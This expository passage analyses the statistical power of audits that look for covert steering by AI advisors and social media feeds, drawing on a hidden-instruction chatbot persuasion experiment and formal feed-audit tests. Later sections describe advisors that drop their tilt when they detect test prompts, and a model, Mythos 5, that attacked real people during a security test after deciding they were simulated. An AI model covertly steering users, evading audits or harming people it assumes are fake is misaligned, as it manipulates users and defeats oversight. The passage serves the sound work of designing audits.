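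Even an honest company can bias a comparison by accident. In the 2012 turnout experiment, some people assigned to see the message also got a phone notification, and some of them opened Facebook because of it. People who logged in were therefore no longer comparable across the groups. Jones and colleagues had to analyze all the matched users instead. About a third of those users did not log in that day, and including them diluted the effect.

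An advisor that is steering has a reason to make the experiment fail, whereas advertisers and platforms both have reasons to want to know whether ads work. The advisor could stop steering while the test runs, put the most persuadable users in the control group, or steer the control group too. An auditor with legal powers could keep the advisor from choosing the control group by randomly assigning users itself, but it would still need some way to verify what each group received.

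The auditor also has to decide what the control group should get. If it gets no advice, the comparison measures the effect of the advice as a whole, and honest advice can also move people toward A, for example because A is the better product. To isolate steering, the auditor must give the control group advice of the same quality without the tilt, and the advisor may disagree about what that would be. An additional group can help. In the 2010 experiment, one group saw the message without the pictures of friends, so Bond and colleagues could estimate the effect of the pictures separately from the rest of the message.

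Without the advisor's cooperation, an auditor can randomize encouragement instead. For example, the auditor could pay a random half of a group of volunteers to consult the advisor before an election. Some people in the paid half won't consult it, and some in the other half will anyway. If payment changes whether 20% of people use the advisor, an effect of half a point among them becomes a difference of 0.1 points between the groups. The auditor then needs 25 times as many people, or about 3.9 million per group. Like a holdout with no advice, this comparison measures the effect of all the advice, tilted or not.

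### When the advice reaches the control group

Suppose steering moves advised receivers 0.5 points toward A, and they move the control group 0.2 points by passing the advice on. The difference between the groups is then 0.3 points, so the auditor needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it, about 436,000 per group. The auditor will also underestimate the effect on both groups.

The 2010 experiment suggests that the effect through friends can be larger than the direct effect. Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people who had not, and estimated that it brought another 280,000 people to the polls through close friends, more than four times the direct effect. Since 98% of users saw the message with pictures, nearly everyone in the control group had friends who had seen it, so the simple difference in turnout between the two groups missed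 most of the total effect. The estimate for friends is less certain than its size suggests, because it multiplies a small effect per friend by a very large number of friendships. But Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012, when about 180,000 extra votes came through friends, twice the direct effect.

A simple comparison between groups can also overstate the effect. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Vazquez-Bare, 2019) discusses a program in Bogotá that paid families when selected children attended school. Some households had both selected and unselected children. If the money also helps the unselected siblings attend, the comparison understates the benefit. But if parents shift their support toward the child who earns the payment, the siblings attend less and the comparison overstates the benefit. Similarly, if an advisor sends its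 users to buy scarce concert tickets, fewer remain for everyone else, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the increase in sales.

A common solution is to randomize in two stages. The auditor first chooses whole groups, such as towns, that will get no advice, then chooses which individuals in the remaining towns will get it. Comparing unadvised people in the two kinds of town measures what spreads from person to person, and comparing advised people with people in the towns without advice measures the full effect on the advised. Because of the design effect, a comparison between towns needs about twice as many people if each town contributes 100 people whose choices have a correlation of 0.01. The method also works only if the influence stays within towns, which online friendships make less likely.

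A market may have no unaffected group. If half of all investors get steered advice and buy more of an asset, they raise its price for the other half too. A holdout can measure how much more the advised investors bought, but not how far they moved the price.

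## Testing what the advisor says or what people do

An auditor can test for steering in the advisor's messages or in outcomes such as votes, purchases and prices, which reflect steering only after people have acted on it. Tests of messages usually have much more power, but an auditor who counts messages without knowing who received them can miss steering entirely.

### Why signals give more power

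Suppose each message favors either A or B, and an unsteered advisor favors each half the time. People also have their own reasons for choosing, so a message only nudges them. Let k be the difference between the probability of choosing A after a message for A and after a message for B. If steering raises the share of messages for A by t, the average receiver's probability of choosing A rises by

ε = k × t.

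Because k is usually well below 1, the tilt in the messages has to be larger than the tilt in the choices. The table shows how large the message tilt must be to produce the half-point shift in the running example, and how many messages an auditor needs to detect it with 80% power.

| Influence of a message (k) | Tilt needed in the messages | Messages needed | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.5 points | 62,000 | 62,000 |
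| 50 points | 1 point | 15,500 | 62,000 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 620 | 62,000 |
| 2 points | 25 points | about 25 | 62,000 |

The less people follow the advice, the more the advisor has to bias it to have the same effect on what they do, which makes the bias easier to detect in the messages.

If steering affects people only through the advisor's messages, their choices can never be more informative about steering than the messages are. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) describes a chain of this kind, in which a platform's inputs determine what it shows, and what it shows influences what users decide. An auditor who had all the messages and knew how people respond to them could simulate the choices and run any outcome test on the simulation. When k is 10 points, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.005 per message and 0.00005 per choice.

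This argument depends on the auditor seeing everything the receivers saw and measuring the right feature of it. For the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied, the right feature was the models' edits rather than their stated opinions.

An auditor can also ask an advisor the same question thousands of times, whereas a voter votes once per contest. But repetition measures the advisor's tilt on that question only. To draw conclusions about the advisor in general, the auditor needs many different questions, and the design effect applies to repeated answers to each.

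Matched prompts provide a further advantage. Suppose an auditor scores answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they favor A, and suspects that rural users get answers one point more favorable to A than urban users do. Average scores differ between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, while repeated answers to the same question vary by only 5. If the auditor asks different questions from rural and urban accounts, the difference between two answers has a variance of

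2 × (20² + 5²) = 850.

If both accounts ask the same question, the variation between questions cancels, and the variance of the difference between the two answers is 2 × 5² = 50. The auditor then needs about 310 matched questions for 80% power, compared with 5,300 unmatched ones per group. The saving is smaller if the tilt varies from question to question.

Matched prompts reveal only differences between the advisor's responses to two versions of a prompt. An advisor that favors A equally for rural and urban users would pass this test. To detect a tilt that affects everyone, the auditor needs another baseline, such as an earlier version of the advisor or fictional candidates whose names the auditor can swap.

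### An experiment that measured both

Velez and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence in their field experiment on covert persuasion. They built a chatbot service that ran on two existing language models and invited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit naturally.
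- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people).** Participants used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The treatment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised that share to 60% by the end.

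The table compares the stealth group with people who had used the unmodified chatbot. The last column divides each difference by its standard error.

| Evidence | Difference | Standard error | People compared | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.018 | 2,566 | 1.9 |
| Rating: "trying to persuade" | 0.128 standard deviations | 0.046 | 2,052 | 2.8 |
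| Rating: "felt biased" | 0.120 standard deviations | 0.044 | 2,052 | 2.7 |
| Conversations arguing the assigned side, per person | 1.208 | 0.057 | 3,160 | 21 |

Attitudes moved very little. When the researchers turned one survey question into a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the vote shifted by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.36. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and the vote by 21 points. Detecting a half-point shift in that vote with 80% power would take about 117,000 participants.

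The test also depended on knowing each person's earlier view. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, so the researchers measured how far each person moved toward the side it argued. If both groups had moved equally far in opposite directions, average support for the policy across everyone would have changed by only about a quarter of that distance.

Ratings changed more. People in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. Both differences were barely significant after correcting for the nine ratings tested (p = 0.049). The stealth group was also less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, but the two groups did not detectably differ in their trust in the chatbot or in how many messages they sent. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter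 persuasion, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

Transcripts gave by far the clearest evidence, even though the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,000 conversations. A classifier flagged conversations in which the chatbot argued the side assigned to that user, averaging 1.21 per person in the stealth group and about 0.01 in each of the other groups. Detecting effects of these sizes with 80% power would take about 4,400 people using attitudes but only about 45 using transcripts. The estimate of 45 is rough because counts of rare events are far from normally distributed in small samples.

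An auditor could do the same with test conversations. Each person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations, so the chatbot argued its assigned side in about 1.9% of them. In 200 similar conversations, it would do so 3.7 times on average, compared with 0.03 times for the unmodified chatbot. If the conversations were independent, an auditor who reported steering after finding at least two such conversations would have about 89% power and almost no false alarms.

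What the advisor said can also be tested after its effects have faded. In the researchers' separate test, which promoted social media, the effect on attitudes had fallen to 0.03 standard deviations nine weeks after the instruction ended and was no longer significant, but the transcripts would have been as informative as on the first day.

### How much power the attitude test had

If the true effect were exactly 0.034 standard deviations, z would average 0.034/0.018, or about 1.9. An identical experiment would then have about 60% power to detect the effect with a one-sided threshold of 1.645, and 47% with a two-sided test.

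These figures assume the estimate is correct, but estimates that reach significance in a test with modest power tend to be too large, because smaller ones would not have reached it. If the true effect was 0.02, the power was only 30%. The smallest effect the experiment could detect with 80% power was about 0.045.

The power would have been much lower if the researchers had not adjusted for earlier attitudes. They had asked each person about basic income six times before the treatment began. If earlier answers predict a share R² of the variance in final answers, adjusting for them leaves 1 − R² of it. The adjustment helps in the same way as matching prompts, because it removes most of the stable differences between people.

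The test of social media attitudes, which made no such adjustment, gives a rough idea of how much the adjustment helped. Its standard error was 0.038 with 2,922 people, equivalent to about 0.040 with 2,566. The adjusted standard error of 0.018 corresponds to about one-fifth of that variance. Without the adjustment, power would have been about 21%, and the researchers would have needed around 12,500 people to get the same precision. The two tests measured different attitudes and scored them differently, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller.

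### Is covert persuasion weak and easy to audit?

Velez and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to produce persuasion that is both effective and undetected. To have a larger effect, a company would have to raise the topic more often or argue more forcefully, and either would be easier to notice. They also argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by auditing the chatbot's responses, because the persuasion has to appear in them.

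This kind of persuasion seems weak even when the topic comes up. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The researchers also replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would arise. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but their attitudes moved no further. The passages naming basic income had a median length of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, so the arguments may have been too brief to persuade.

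The researchers acknowledge that a weak effect could still matter. The estimated shift of 1 percentage point is twice the shift in the running example. If it were real and reached a million voters, it would move the margin by 20,000 votes.

The study gives less support to the claim that outsiders could detect such persuasion, because the researchers wrote the instruction themselves. They knew the topic and which side the chatbot argued to each user, and they had transcripts from a control group. An outsider would have to search through many possible aims, though this only modestly increases the amount of data needed. The comparison was also easy because an unmodified chatbot almost never argues about basic income unprompted. A tilt in how a chatbot answers common questions about candidates would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

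The researchers list reasons the effect could be smaller or larger in other settings. They studied one issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues or in prominent elections. Their payments and added features also probably created more opportunities for steering than ordinary use would. However, they kept the instruction deliberately restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources, and participants had used the service for only four weeks beforehand. A company could also try to move users to the left or right in general, which would change answers on many topics and give auditors more chances to detect the steering.

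### Auditing whole feeds

Social media feeds raise the same problem as chatbot answers, and researchers have developed formal tests for them. Cen and Shah consider rules that a platform should treat two kinds of user similarly, for example by showing the same medical advice to people on the left and on the right. The auditor creates two hypothetical users who differ only in that respect and runs the platform's algorithm on both. The test works as follows:

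1. Collect m items from each feed.
2. Fit the same statistical model to both feeds. This gives two sets of estimates, θ̂ and θ̂′, each containing r numbers.
3. Report a violation if

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − α).

Here I is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a feed reveals the numbers in the model. The last term is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α.

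If the auditor measures only the share of items that favor A, the estimates are two proportions, p̂ and p̂′. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rule becomes

(p̂ − p̂′)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) ≥ 7.68/m.

With 100 items per feed and shares near 50%, the auditor reports a violation when the shares differ by about 14 percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point difference with 80% power takes about 1,570 items per feed.

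The auditor needs "black-box" access, meaning the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs. The test doesn't require real users, personal data or knowledge of how the algorithm works.

Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds become very long, a platform that passes their test has feeds so similar that nobody could reliably tell from a user's decisions which feed that user had seen. The test assumes a maximally gullible user who extracts everything possible from each item and has no other influences. Real people skim, doubt and hold prior views, so their decisions reveal less about the feed.

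This guarantee applies to one pair of feeds at a time and does not limit the total effect. If one feed has 100 items and a five-point tilt toward A, and the other has no tilt, the test detects the difference only about 11% of the time. Yet if k is 10 points, the same tilt in a million feeds moves the margin by 10,000 votes. The auditor would have to pool many pairs to detect the tilt reliably.

A platform can also pass the audit more easily by making its feeds more varied. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to show users a wider range of views. But it also makes steering harder to detect. If the standard deviation of the items doubles while their tilted average stays the same, the auditor needs four times as many items to detect the tilt.

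Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, pool the evidence across users. They compare each user's actual feed with a *reference feed*, which is what the platform would have shown if it had considered only that user's interests. Comparing against this baseline can detect a tilt that affects everyone. The auditor measures the distance between each user's two feeds by adding up the absolute differences in how often each type of content appears. The auditor tests whether the average distance is below a tolerated level, a, or above a higher level, b, that counts as a violation.

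In the simpler version of their problem, where items are independent, the number of items needed from each user is at most a constant times

√(n/(b⁴δU)) + na²/b⁴ + na/b² + n^(2/3)/(Ub^(4/3)).

Here n is the number of content types, U the number of users and δ the allowed probability of error. The first and last terms shrink as the number of users grows. The two middle terms do not, but they are zero if the auditor tolerates no difference. The table leaves out the unknown constant and sets n to 100, b to 0.1, a to 0.01 and δ to 5%.

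| Users | Terms that shrink with more users | Terms due to the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 452 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 200 |
| 1 million | 4 | 200 |

With no tolerance and many users, the smallest detectable distance falls in proportion to the number of users to the power −1/4. The over-dispersion test has the same rate because it also sums squared differences.

The tolerance makes the audit harder because squared differences can be misleading. A total difference of 0.01 concentrated on two types of content has about the same sum of squares as a total difference of 0.07 spread evenly over 100 types. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs a reasonably detailed record of each user's feed, which adding more users does not provide.

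Huleihel and Refael's full method follows feeds over time and allows each item to depend on the one before it. They point out that an uncooperative platform could comply during a one-time test and break the rules afterwards. Longer monitoring makes this harder, but the auditor has to see each type of content often enough to measure what follows it, so rare types can make the audit much longer.

The method needs much more access than Cen and Shah's. The platform has to supply anonymous copies of both the actual and the reference feed for every user. Huleihel and Refael acknowledge that an auditor may struggle to get both, and a platform that wanted to hide steering could steer the reference feed the same way. They also offer a version that needs only black-box access and compares matched pairs of real or hypothetical users.

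If a platform heavily tilts the feeds of one user in 100 and leaves the rest alone, the average distance across users may stay within the tolerance, and the test would then miss the steering. Huleihel and Refael still prefer the average because a test built around the most gullible user could raise too many false alarms, and because people could create fake accounts to trigger it.

### When the message counts look normal

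An auditor might have only totals, such as how many messages favoring A an advisor sent. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender whose audience can observe how often it sends each message but not how it chooses among them. The paper treats any change as undetectable if it leaves these frequencies the same.

Their main example uses the same numbers as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example. A dealer sells used cars, 30% of which are good, and buyers are willing to buy a car if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The dealer promises to rate every car "pass" or "fail", passing all the good cars and an equal number of bad ones. For 1,000 cars, the dealer can keep or break the promise as follows.

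| | Good cars passed | Bad cars passed | Total passed | Total failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As promised | 300 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
| After the swap | 0 | 600 | 600 | 400 |

The dealer sells 600 cars either way. After the swap, every buyer gets a bad car and the dealer keeps the good ones, which are worth more unsold. An auditor who counted only passes and fails would see no difference, even with unlimited data.

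Sometimes the sender has no reason to make such a swap. Lin and Liu compare the dealer with a school that grades its students for employers and gains more from placing good students than weak ones. Swapping the grades of good and weak students would hurt the school, so the grade totals are enough to keep it honest. Lin and Liu also show that the sender gains nothing from a swap if it cares only about how many people act, not which cars they buy or which students they hire.

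That last result may not protect an election, even though an advisor who wants A to win cares only about the number of votes. Lin and Liu's model assumes that a given message always produces the same action, but real receivers respond differently to the same message, and an advisor can exploit this.

Suppose half of the million receivers are undecided and half are settled. An undecided receiver picks A with 51% probability after a message for A and 49% probability after a message for B. Messages do not affect settled receivers, who as a group split evenly between A and B. The advisor sends 500,000 messages for each side.

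| | Messages to undecided receivers | Messages to settled receivers | Expected choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 250,000 for A, 250,000 for B | 250,000 for A, 250,000 for B | 500,000 |
| With steering | 500,000 for A | 500,000 for B | 505,000 |

The steering produces exactly the half-point shift in the running example, but the message totals do not change, so any test based on those totals has power equal to its false-alarm rate.

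To find the steering, the auditor has to match each message with its receiver's circumstances. If the auditor knows who is undecided, five messages to undecided receivers are enough to report steering with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, because an unsteered advisor would favor A in all five only once in 32 times. Even a poor indicator of who is undecided would work with more messages. If the auditor correctly classifies only 55% of receivers in each group, 55% of messages to those labeled undecided favor A under steering. Detecting that takes about 620 messages by the earlier formula.

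The auditor can create this connection in test prompts by describing a different user in each version, but the test works only if the auditor varies the right characteristic. An advisor that has observed someone for months may identify that person as undecided using details that no short prompt contains.

### Privacy

Records that link messages to people's circumstances can contain sensitive information about politics, health or money. Cen and Shah use hypothetical users partly to avoid this problem. Huleihel and Refael argue that their audit reveals nothing further about users, because the platform already has the data and gives the auditor anonymous feeds. This argument is weaker for chatbot transcripts, because a conversation can identify its author even without a name.

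People can volunteer to share their conversations, but few do. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in 1,000. Of those they later assigned to groups, 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states. A randomized comparison can still use such a sample, but the results may not show how the advisor treats everyone else.

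A pooled test does not require individual records. In the example with undecided and settled receivers, the auditor needs only four totals, the number of messages for A and for B in each group. A company or a trusted third party could calculate these and add random noise before giving them to the auditor. One person with one message changes a total by at most one, so a little noise hides that person's contribution. If an unsteered advisor sends 500,000 messages to undecided receivers, the number for A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 354. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 raises this only to about 367.

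The auditor then has to trust whoever calculated the totals. The auditor could ask to check a random sample of the underlying records under confidentiality rules, which would expose far fewer people than handing over all of them.

### Do test prompts represent live use?

An audit with test prompts measures how the advisor answers the auditor. Its answers to real users may differ simply because real conversations are longer and more varied.

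Velez and colleagues encountered this while developing their hidden instruction. They tried it on 100 opening messages from real conversations, and the chatbot raised basic income in 30% of cases when told to argue for it and in 23% when told to argue against it. In the first week of live use, the topic came up for 29% of users assigned the argument in favor and 16% of those assigned the argument against. The short tests had understated the difference between the two versions, even though they used real messages and the same models and settings.

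An AI advisor might also answer differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

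Suppose an advisor drops its tilt on any prompt it flags as a test, and it flags a share s of the auditor's prompts. The average tilt in the auditor's data is then only (1 − s) times the tilt that real users get, so the auditor needs 1/(1 − s)² times as many messages. For a five-point tilt, the requirement rises from 620 messages to about 2,500 if the advisor flags half the prompts, and to 62,000 if it flags 90%. With 62,000 messages, testing signals takes as much data as testing choices did in the running example. If the advisor flags every test prompt, the auditor can't detect the tilt with any number of messages.

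A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident in which the AI model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In recreations of the situation, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. A model that thinks the people it affects are simulated might therefore steer more in an audit than in live use, so the auditor cannot assume that test prompts understate the problem.

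The best check is to compare test answers with answers to similar questions in real conversations that users or the company agree to share. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT reduced the problem by using real people's accounts, although the researchers still chose the questions. To detect a five-point difference between test and live answers with 80% power, an auditor needs about 1,570 answers of each kind. A difference would show that the auditor cannot rely on the test prompts alone, but it would not prove that the advisor recognizes tests, because real users may phrase their questions differently.
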